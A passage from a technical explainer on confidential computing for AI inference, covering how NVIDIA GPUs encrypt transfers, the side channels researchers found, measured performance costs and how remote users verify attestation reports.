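In the textbook version, both sides start with the same large prime p and number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, mod p, which gives both g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the two messages are 8 and 19, and both sides compute 2. At realistic sizes, the host cannot compute the result from the two messages.

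The driver checks the GPU's identity, which is based on a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Without this check, a hostile host could answer the key exchange in the GPU's place, agree on a key with the confidential VM and read everything sent afterwards.

Both sides then derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Of these, 32 are for the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for drivers in the operating system's kernel. GPU programs can run only after the attestation check succeeds.

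### Copying through the staging buffer

Suppose the chatbot's software has turned the doctor's text into tokens, which are now in the confidential VM's private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the tokens and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer, along with an authentication code, here called a tag.

A copy engine fetches the encrypted tokens and their tag over the PCIe link and calculates the tag again. If the two tags match, it decrypts the tokens into the protected region. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails with an error. The answer returns the same way, except that the copy engine encrypts it and the software in the VM decrypts it. The chatbot's own code needs no changes.

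The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. In simplified form:

C = P xor S(K, n)

P, C and K are the plaintext, ciphertext and key, as before. S is a stream of random-looking bits that depends on K and on n, a 96-bit number called the initialization vector. The authentication tag also depends on K and n.

The two sides must never use the same n twice with one key. If they did, an eavesdropper could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out the stream, leaving C1 xor C2 = P1 xor P2, which shows exactly where the two messages differ. The software therefore increases n after every message and replaces the key before it runs out of values for n.

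Counting also prevents replay. The confidential VM and the GPU each keep their own count, and the receiver always uses its own value of n, ignoring any value sent with the message. Suppose the host records message 57 and sends it again when message 58 is due. The GPU calculates the tag with n = 58, finds that it doesn't match and rejects the message. Swapping two messages or leaving one out fails for the same reason. The link to the GPU thus has the freshness protection that Intel dropped from main memory on its servers.

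### Wiping the GPU before reuse

A confidential VM's main memory becomes unreadable once the processor discards the key that encrypts it. But the GPU holds data unencrypted, so that data stays readable until something overwrites it.

The GPU wipes some of its memory while it is in use. When the VM's driver frees a block of GPU memory, it sends SEC2 a series of signed commands to fill the block with zeros. SEC2 checks each signature before acting, so the host cannot alter the commands.

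The main wipe happens between customers. When the confidential VM shuts down and the driver exits, the GPU locks until the next reset. In confidential mode, the GPU accepts the driver only once per start, so the host cannot attach a new VM to memory that still holds the old customer's data. The reset triggers the same sequence as before, in which the firmware wipes the memory and keys, sets up the firewalls and opens the PCIe link.

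### Plain text inside the package

Wang and Oswald list the H100 as having memory encryption in a comparison table, but write that the details are unclear. Gu, Stephen and colleagues state that the GPU does not encrypt its memory while running and relies on access control alone.

The methods that protect memory on CPUs transfer badly to accelerators, partly because of speed. *SoK*, a review by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, explains that a CPU reads memory in lines of 64 bytes, and full protection needs one counter and one authentication code per line. Accelerators read kilobytes or megabytes at a time, so a single access would require many counters and codes. A research design called LITE keeps data encrypted in GPU memory and decrypts it in the arithmetic units, but this takes up computing time.

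The other reason is that the H100's memory consists of stacks of chips inside the same sealed package as the GPU. A server's main memory sits on plug-in modules, and an attacker can place an interposer between a module and its socket. To read data passing between the H100's GPU and its memory, an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections while the GPU was running. Gu and colleagues describe this as difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what confidential mode covers.

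The design therefore assumes that nobody will succeed in such an attack. Wang and colleagues agree that the physical threat to stacked memory is minimal. The assumption seems reasonable if the attacker is a cloud company's administrator or a technician with ordinary tools. It is weaker if the attacker is a government or a large operator, which could practise on spare GPUs before attacking the target. Both teams judged how difficult the attack would be, but neither tried it.

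The argument also depends on how the memory is packaged. Many GPUs have separate memory chips soldered to the circuit board, and Wang and colleagues consider these open to probing unless the GPU encrypts the memory.

### Scanning the registers

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's barriers on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential VM. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers. They also replaced a standard encryption library with a modified copy to see when NVIDIA's closed-source software called the library.

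To test the firewall, they wrote a program that acted as a hostile host. It read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly all register fields from the host. The scan did not test whether the host could still write to them.

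It also doesn't show whether the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, and Gu and colleagues have asked the company to explain why these fields stay readable. They identified one value the host can see in the register space, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. The host could use it to count faults, but faults are rare and the researchers rate the risk as low.

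### Readable queue metadata

The driver in the confidential VM controls the GPU by sending commands to the GSP, which sends back status messages. Both pass through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues recorded this traffic, decoded it with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit, and then looked at the same memory from the hypervisor.

The contents of the commands and replies were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not. The hypervisor could read the pointers to the next message in each queue, the sequence numbers and the number of queue slots each message filled. Messages that fill more than one slot are unusual enough that an observer can identify the type of command with high accuracy.

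An attacker can easily find the queues because a table in shared memory lists the addresses of all their parts. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can search memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own address, then follow the other entries to the queues.

A hostile host can therefore follow what the driver is asking the GPU to do, and when. The researchers did not recover any prompts, answers or weights this way, and they did not break the encryption of the commands. They also warn that the host could change the queue pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands, but they do not report a test in which the GPU ran a command out of order.

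They found similar gaps in two routes that use SEC2. The host can read the commands for wiping freed memory, though it cannot change them. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so the host can also tamper with the signal that tells the driver the wiping is done. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat a block of memory as empty before it has been wiped. The wipe at the next reset does not depend on that signal, so a forged signal does not by itself expose one customer's data to the next.

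The second route sets up the channels for moving memory between the CPU and GPU. Its queue pointers are unprotected too, so a host could point SEC2 to the host's own commands. SEC2 should reject those commands because they lack a valid signature.

### Timing differences

Concerns about timing are older than the H100. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues) criticised earlier proposals for GPU TEEs for not addressing side channels, and demonstrated an attack to show how serious the problem was.

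On the H100, Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP over the life of one confidential VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to make a request exceeded the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone who can time the requests could therefore tell large transfers from small ones.

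This modest leak reveals something about the size of a transfer but nothing about its contents. These transfers carry management data for the GSP, while prompts and weights should travel through the copy engines. The researchers took their timings from inside the confidential VM, where they controlled the driver. A host would have to estimate the same times by watching the shared queues, and they did not test how well that works.

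Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the queue metadata, and either making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

### What the researchers had to infer

The GPU's internal firmware is closed, so parts of this account are informed guesses. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct, but they argue that it doesn't affect security because the customer has to trust both units anyway. They also could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2, since this happens entirely inside the GPU.

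The larger gap concerns CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA handles the prompts, the weights and the code that processes them, and its code for sending them to the GPU is closed source. The researchers' modified encryption library let them see CUDA fetch keys for the copy engines and SEC2. They could not follow the data itself, so they described how the transfers probably work and marked the security of this route as unknown.

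Their description matches the one by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, in which everything that crosses the link is encrypted. But that account comes from NVIDIA and its cloud partner, so the route that carries the doctor's prompt has the least independent evidence behind it.

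## Linking many accelerators, and the cost in speed

A single protected GPU is enough only for a model that fits in its memory. NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100, has 183 GB of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid. The language model Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, so even at one byte each its weights need at least three B200s.

Engineers often split such a model using tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every layer's weights. Suppose a layer has to compute 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. One GPU calculates 12, another calculates 10, and neither can continue until both have the total, 22. This exchange of partial results, called an all-reduce, happens twice in every layer, as Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* A model with 60 layers would therefore need 120 exchanges per token.

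The partial results travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. The results depend on the prompt, so someone who can read this traffic may learn something about the patient's record.

### Encrypting the links between GPUs

Hopper, the H100's generation, protects a group of GPUs by giving the whole group to one customer. In a mode called Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA released for general use in April 2025, one confidential VM gets all eight GPUs in a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink. Other customers cannot use the links while the VM runs, but a physical tap on NVLink would pick up unencrypted data. A customer who needs only two GPUs still has to take all eight.

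Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200 and B300, also encrypts NVLink. The switches then carry only ciphertext, so several customers can share them, and the operator can assign one, two, four or eight GPUs to a VM. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on a B300 server. Two GPUs in one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s, and separate VMs ran side by side on different GPUs.

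The operator still controls the switches through a program called Fabric Manager. A customer can check the state of the CPU and GPUs, but Yin and Wang found no way to verify which version of Fabric Manager is running or how it has set up the routes. Encryption should keep the data secret even if the operator misroutes it.

Encrypting NVLink also stops the NVSwitches from adding up the GPUs' partial results, as they can on an ordinary server, because the switches cannot read the encrypted numbers. On Blackwell, the GPUs therefore have to pass the results around and do the additions themselves.

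Confidential mode also affects models that span several servers, because it blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally do. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across to the second CPU and then to the second GPU. They did not measure the delay.

### Admitting devices to private memory

Three industry standards, SPDM, IDE and TDISP, together let a device read a confidential VM's private memory without a staging buffer. NVIDIA's driver already uses SPDM to agree on keys with the GPU. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the PCIe link in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device enters and leaves a VM's protected area.

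Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Both rely on a security manager on the CPU side and another on the device. Gu and colleagues and the Linux developers describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The two security managers set up a secure channel over SPDM.
2. They install matching keys at the two ends of the PCIe link, and the hardware starts encrypting the traffic.
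3. The device locks its settings so that the host cannot change them after the check.
4. The confidential VM receives the device's certificates and measurements, and accepts or rejects it.
5. The processor lets an accepted device read and write the VM's private memory. A marker bit in each packet identifies the trusted traffic.

AMD runs the CPU's security manager as firmware on a separate processor, while Intel and Arm run it as software in a protected mode of the main CPU, according to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a December 2025 request to add these features to Linux.

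Direct access removes both the extra copy and the software encryption, but it requires more trust in the device. A GPU that works through a staging buffer can reach only what the VM puts there. Once the VM gives the GPU access to its private memory, a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose other data in the VM. Gu and colleagues note that this is why TDX Connect includes the device in the trusted computing base.

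Hardware support for direct access arrived before the software. Recent AMD processors already support it, as Asad and colleagues note, and NVIDIA has built it into Blackwell. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU also has to support link encryption. The Linux kernel's merge record shows that link encryption entered version 6.19, but the staging buffer remains necessary until the later steps work too. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy proposed code for locking and accepting devices on AMD systems (*PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest*). A month later, Xu proposed link encryption for Intel systems (*PCI/TSM: PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*) and called the target, Linux 7.1, "quite aggressive". Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that direct access was not yet shipping on their combination of TDX and B200 GPUs.

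### Vera Rubin and other accelerators

NVIDIA's next design extends protection from a server to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents it as the company's third generation of confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* lists the rack's protections as TDISP, PCIe link encryption, NVLink encryption, and encryption of the direct connections between CPUs and GPUs.

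NVIDIA's comparison table lists confidential computing as supported on its Vera CPU but "NA" on Grace, the previous CPU. Earlier racks combined Blackwell GPUs with Grace, so they presumably could not run a confidential VM on the CPU side. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for the new rack, but this is the manufacturer's claim, not an outside measurement.

| Design | Status | Public evidence |
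|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight GPUs for one customer | General release in April 2025 | Speed tests by other companies |
| Blackwell, encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs | In use | Speed tests and a trial of shared switches by other companies |
| Direct access to private memory | Hardware available, Linux support incomplete in March 2026 | Standards and published code |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced | NVIDIA's own description |

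The speed tests do not show whether the encryption would withstand an attack. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, assume the encryption is secure and measure only how much it reduces speed.

NVIDIA is not the only company that makes protected accelerators. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) also lists Graphcore's IPUs, another type of AI chip. Any company that makes PCIe devices can use TDISP. SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's CPUs, so an accelerator from any company, including AMD, must support the device's side of TDISP before a VM can admit it. All the speed tests below used NVIDIA GPUs, so their results may not apply to accelerators from AMD, Google or others.

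### Where the time goes

Protection barely slows the arithmetic itself. Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300 without involving the CPU. It took 7,029 milliseconds with protection off and 7,038 with it on. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, found that GPU programs on an H100 took 0.48% longer on average, provided they did not fetch data from main memory while running.

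The delays arise when the CPU and GPU communicate. The CPU starts each piece of work on the GPU with a command called a launch. Suppose that generating a token takes 200 launches and that each takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) longer in confidential mode. This adds 1 millisecond, which is 5% of a 20-millisecond step but only 1.25% of an 80-millisecond step. The delay therefore matters less on a busy server, where steps are longer because each one produces a token for many conversations at once.

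In practice, protection adds more time to each launch than in this example. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it. With eight linked GPUs, a protected launch took about 31 microseconds.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a series of launches as a "CUDA graph", which the CPU then starts with a single command. Asad and Grunseid simulated a step with 181 launches. When the CPU issued them one by one, confidential mode raised the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With all the launches in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

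They estimate the delay per step by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. This fits their test of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, in which about 185 launches account for an extra 2.28 milliseconds. The estimate fits the simulation less well. It predicts about 2.2 milliseconds for 181 separate launches, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds, so launches cannot be the only source of delay.

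Researchers also disagree about why launches are slow. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted command channel to the GPU. Yang and colleagues traced most of the delay on their H100 to calls that TDX makes when the VM has to interact with anything outside it. Verma and Drean found that most of the time goes into preparation before the encryption, and say only NVIDIA can explain it.

A second delay occurs after each step, when the CPU has to read the new token back from the GPU. Normally the CPU requests the copy and prepares the next step while the copy is in progress. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the staging buffer and the program has to wait for it to finish, so the GPU sits idle until the next step is ready.

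Asad and Grunseid measured this on one B200 running Qwen3-8B, a small model, with 64 simultaneous requests. The time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, so a 300-token summary for the doctor would take about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6. The remedy is to have a separate program thread wait for the copy. In their single-GPU test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

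Large copies slow down too. On Yin and Wang's B300, the CPU-to-GPU transfer rate fell from 55 to 11 GB/s. This hardly affects text generation, since the weights and KV cache normally stay on the GPU, but it slows start-up. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 120 billion parameters, took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that opened several secure channels at once. Asad and Grunseid found no gain from adding CPU threads, but their threads all shared one channel.

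### What NVLink encryption adds

Asad and Grunseid attribute nearly all of the remaining slowdown on several GPUs to NVLink encryption. Direct copies between B200s lost 11 to 18% of their speed, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They put the loss for all-reduce at about 10%, but their figures of 156 GB/s with protection and 185 GB/s without imply 16%.

Encryption probably explains only part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean made the same comparison on Hopper, where NVLink stays unencrypted. In confidential mode, small exchanges took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell. Large transfers lost 6% of their speed on Hopper and 11% on Blackwell. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from the confidential mode itself. Asad and Grunseid could not see this because they tested only Blackwell.

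How a model is divided also affects how much speed it loses. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s, one request at a time. It kept 59% of its normal speed across four GPUs but only 46% across eight, because each all-reduce involves more GPUs.

### Measurements on the B200 and H100

For their main result, Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200s and kept the disks and model files the same, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the TDX protection of the VM between runs. They served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model that uses about 6 billion parameters for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. Each figure compares medians of five runs. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%.

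The loss in speed was greater for shorter answers, rising to 14.4% at 256 tokens. This is because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between the GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Results from single runs like this one vary by about two percentage points.

These results depend on modified software. With the standard version of SGLang, another program for serving models, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% on a single B200. Asad and Grunseid contrast this with a loss of under 1% after modification, but they measured that on a model with 72 billion parameters. A larger model has longer steps, which would reduce the percentage even without the modification. Their before-and-after test of the separate thread is better evidence that the modified software reduces the loss.

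Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a cloud machine with a single H100. They tested Mistral-7B at ten requests per second and Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. Protection increased the wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the lower, protected speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

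The larger model slowed down more, which seems to contradict the rule that overhead matters less for larger models. A likely reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral. The lower request rate may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues did not profile the hardware or software, so their data are not enough to determine the cause.

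Hardware protection also slows training. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13% longer at 16-bit precision and 24% longer at 8-bit precision, where the arithmetic is faster and communication takes up a larger share of the time. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 32%. The largest losses came in runs that updated only a small set of added weights. These runs do less arithmetic, so fixed delays make up more of their total time.

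### Why published figures disagree

The slowdown reported for text generation ranges from about 1% to more than 60%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a figure near the low end, and Schambach and colleagues give one at the high end.

| Test | GPU | Serving software | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang, modified | 4 to 256 requests | 1.0 to 7.5% |
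| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | SGLang, modified | 32 requests | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, standard | Several | 13 to 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM, standard | 1 request | 48% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 version | 64 requests, then 1 | 35.0%, then 62.8% |

Software probably explains most of the spread. Schambach and colleagues used an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, while Verma and Drean found a delay of only about 1% per token with a later version that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Their GPUs and models also differed, so the update does not explain all of the improvement. Some standard settings also slow down confidential mode. Yin and Wang found that a vLLM feature for preparing steps in advance normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 in confidential mode.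 Switching it off recovered 57% of the lost speed.

A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage of its speed, because the arithmetic takes less time while the fixed delays stay the same. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. But the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, and most of their headline figures come from single runs.

The measured slowdown can vary with load, even within one experiment. Wang and colleagues also ran tests with a fixed number of requests running at all times. With Qwen, the protected H100 reached its limit at 32 requests, while the unprotected one still had spare capacity. The typical wait for the first token was then 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, a sevenfold difference. At 40 and 50 requests, with both systems near their limits, the difference was 9.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15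 to 25% extra capacity on a similar machine and then testing with real traffic.

Latency and throughput also give different percentages for the same slowdown. In Verma and Drean's test with one request, the time between tokens rose by 118%, while throughput fell by 48%.

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the outcome. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Yin and Wang all work for companies that sell confidential computing, though the last two pairs still reported large slowdowns. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its table includes a loss of 7.5%. NVIDIA also ran its unprotected baseline without an optional feature that speeds up communication between GPUs, so the loss compared with the fastest ordinary set-up may be larger.

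## How a remote user checks what is running

A server with confidential mode switched off looks the same from outside as one with it on, except that it answers the doctor's prompt a little faster. An altered serving program is just as hard to spot. Before sending anything, the doctor's software therefore needs evidence of which chip and code will receive the patient's record.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, defined a common vocabulary for this in RFC 9334, known as the RATS architecture. *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina) describes its main roles. The attester, here the server's TEE, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values (the measurements expected of approved software) and with endorsements such as the chip maker's certificates. The relying party, here the doctor's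 software, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send the data.

The evidence can travel by two routes. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier and then passes the result to the relying party. One program can also be both relying party and verifier. In Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform that Miladinovic and colleagues work on, the client receives the evidence and checks it against its own policy file.

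### Hashing each component

Each stage of the start-up hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a running value:

new = H(old, H(component))

H is a cryptographic hash function. In a toy version, let every component hash to a number below 100, and let H(old, h) be the last two digits of 3 × old + h. Suppose the firmware, kernel and serving program hash to 12, 45 and 7. Starting from 0, the running value becomes 12, then 81, then 50. If someone alters the kernel so it hashes to 46, the values are 12, 82 and 53. Loading the kernel before the firmware gives 45, 47 and 48. The final value therefore depends on every component and their loading order.

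With the toy function, an attacker could easily design a component that brings the value back to 50. Nobody knows how to do this with the functions that real chips use. A malicious kernel can misreport the programs it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the kernel's hash, and later software cannot remove that record.

Secure boot, which the GPU uses, blocks unsigned software. Measured boot instead signs measurements of the software, as *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) explains. With measured boot, the machine runs whatever the host loads, and the remote party decides afterwards whether to trust it.

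### The CPU's report

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the process on AMD processors in detail. Private Processing runs language models in TEEs for tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages.

AMD's secure processor hashes the memory pages that hold the initial virtual machine, along with information about each page, into a "launch digest". The digest covers the firmware, the kernel, its start-up options and a small temporary file system. The temporary file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before use. Programs in the main file system then check the serving software. Any change to these components either alters the launch digest or causes a later check to fail.

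When a phone connects, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, as a challenge.
2. The confidential VM generates a new key pair. It asks the secure processor for a report and supplies hashes that cover the new public key and the challenge.
3. The secure processor adds the launch digest, the firmware versions and the VM's security settings, and signs the report.
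4. The phone checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key through an intermediate key to AMD's root key, which the app already contains. It also checks for revoked certificates and rejects firmware below a minimum version.
5. The phone compares the measurements with approved values and makes sure that the report covers its own challenge and the public key of this connection.

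The chip derives the signing key from the version numbers of all its updatable parts and a secret fixed in the hardware, so a chip with old firmware has a different key and cannot pass as up to date. On Intel TDX, an enclave called the quoting enclave signs the report.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Meta's service lacked this protection. An attacker who compromised a single session could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone's opening message in every report.

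### The GPU's report

The GPU is also an attester, and software in the confidential VM acts as its verifier. Gu and colleagues traced the attestation steps on an H100.

The verifier first collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for the attestation key, which signs the reports, and one for the identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip. The driver supplies the other three, for the provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain. It then checks the signatures and queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

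The GPU derives its attestation key by mixing its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware. It uses this key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and the firmware version. The verifier uses these details to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures and certificates, and compares each record against the reference values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready", and it starts accepting work.

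NVIDIA supplies the chip, the certificates, the revocation information and the reference values. A remote user can confirm that the firmware matches what NVIDIA published, but the check includes no independent assessment of that firmware.

Meta downloads the reference values in advance, and the host passes them to the VM at start-up. This is safe as long as the VM checks NVIDIA's signatures, which the host cannot forge. Meta also permits only the GPU firmware and NVSwitch versions in its own data centres. If the check fails, the VM shuts down.

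The phone verifies the VM it connects to, that VM verifies a second VM that runs the model, and the second VM verifies its GPU. The phone can rely on the later checks because the measurements cover the code that performs them.

### Releasing a key

A model owner can make attestation a condition for handing over the weights. Many companies already keep passwords and keys in a central service that gives them only to approved programs. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, a program identifies itself with an account, and the key service trusts Kubernetes to have assigned it correctly, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. If the operator runs Kubernetes, it could assign that account to a program of its own. Attestation gives the key service stronger evidence:

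1. The model owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the cloud, where the host can store but not read them.
2. The confidential VM starts, checks its GPU and generates a key pair.
3. The key service sends a challenge, and the VM returns a CPU report that covers the challenge and its public key.
4. The service checks the report and uses the VM's public key to encrypt the key for the weights.
5. The VM decrypts first the key and then the weights inside its protected memory, and sends the weights to the GPU over the encrypted link.

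The report has to cover the public key. Otherwise the host could forward a valid report with its own public key, and the service would encrypt the model's key in a way the host could decrypt.

The same method lets a restarted VM open its encrypted disk. The VM's memory key can't be used for this because it disappears at shutdown. Whoever writes the service's list of approved measurements decides which programs receive the model, so the model's owner has to run the service or trust the party that does.

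### What a hash proves

A matching hash shows which program the server runs, but not whether that program is harmless. If the approved list includes a program that saves prompts, the doctor's software will accept it.

Someone therefore has to inspect the source code, and others need a way to confirm that the program on the server came from that code. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because the tools insert the date or a folder name. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, points out that customers usually still have to trust the cloud company for any start-up software that is not open source and independently reproducible.

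The approved list also has to change often, because Meta replaces its base VM image about once a week. A fixed list of hashes in the WhatsApp app would soon be out of date, so the app instead contains the public key of a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta submits the hash of each new component, and Cloudflare records it and returns a signed, dated proof. The VM includes these proofs in its attestation, and the phone rejects any component that lacks a proof.

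Meta could still publish a program that copies prompts, but running it would leave a record in this log that outsiders can find. This also makes it hard to secretly give one targeted user different software. Apple uses a similar log for its Private Cloud Compute service, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk.

An old software version with a known security hole still has a valid entry in the log, so Meta makes its proofs expire, after a few weeks for the base image. The company also publishes a list of withdrawn components every three hours, and each signature on that list lasts 24 hours. A hostile host might try to turn back the VM's clock to make an expired proof look valid, so the VM takes the time from an authenticated source and counts forward with a timer that the hypervisor cannot influence.

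Meta promises the programs only to "eligible researchers" and sometimes delays their release, typically by up to 90 days, while suppliers fix security flaws. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private, so outsiders can tell that a model has changed but not how. The log is a simple list, so users have to trust Cloudflare more than they would with a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders detect a deleted or altered entry.

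### A GPU report from another machine

All these checks can succeed even if the report comes from the wrong device. An NVIDIA report shows that a real GPU is running approved firmware, but it is not tied to any particular confidential VM.

Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap in their TEE.fail attack. They had extracted a signing key from a CPU, so they could forge a CPU report for an unprotected VM. They then borrowed a valid report from a GPU in another machine, and it passed the checks. A fresh challenge does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other GPU, which signs a new report.

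The forged CPU report was more serious than the borrowed GPU report, because the prompt passes through the unprotected VM before it reaches any GPU. The borrowed report only hides that the GPU is also unprotected. If the CPU report is authentic, the VM's measured driver should agree on keys with the GPU it has checked, and a different GPU could not decrypt the data. If a customer checks only the GPU report, the attacker does not need to forge a CPU report.

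A CPU report could also name the GPU the VM is using, so the customer could match the two. This would catch a careless substitution, but an attacker who can forge the CPU report can write any GPU's identity into it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged reports on Intel TDX by interfering with writes to memory.

### Diverting the connection

The doctor's software must also check that the TEE in the report is the one that receives the prompt. The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Normally, a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named website, and the server uses the matching private key to sign part of the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up the encryption. This identifies the server but doesn't show what software it is running.

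Attested TLS adds evidence of what the server is running, which ordinary TLS doesn't provide. Intel's version, RA-TLS, puts the attestation report in the server's certificate and goes back to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). That paper already mentions relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents evidence about another machine as its own.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) report a different weakness, which they call diversion, in RA-TLS and in a draft for an IETF standard. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client can verify that a real TEE is running the right code but not whose machine it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to another TEE running the same code, and every check will succeed.

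Diverting a prompt to a second, identical TEE can expose it, because the attacker can choose a machine in a private laboratory with equipment attached to its memory. A physical attack on that one machine then threatens users of every server that runs the same code. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation owns a machine, likewise treats diversion as a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible.

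### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

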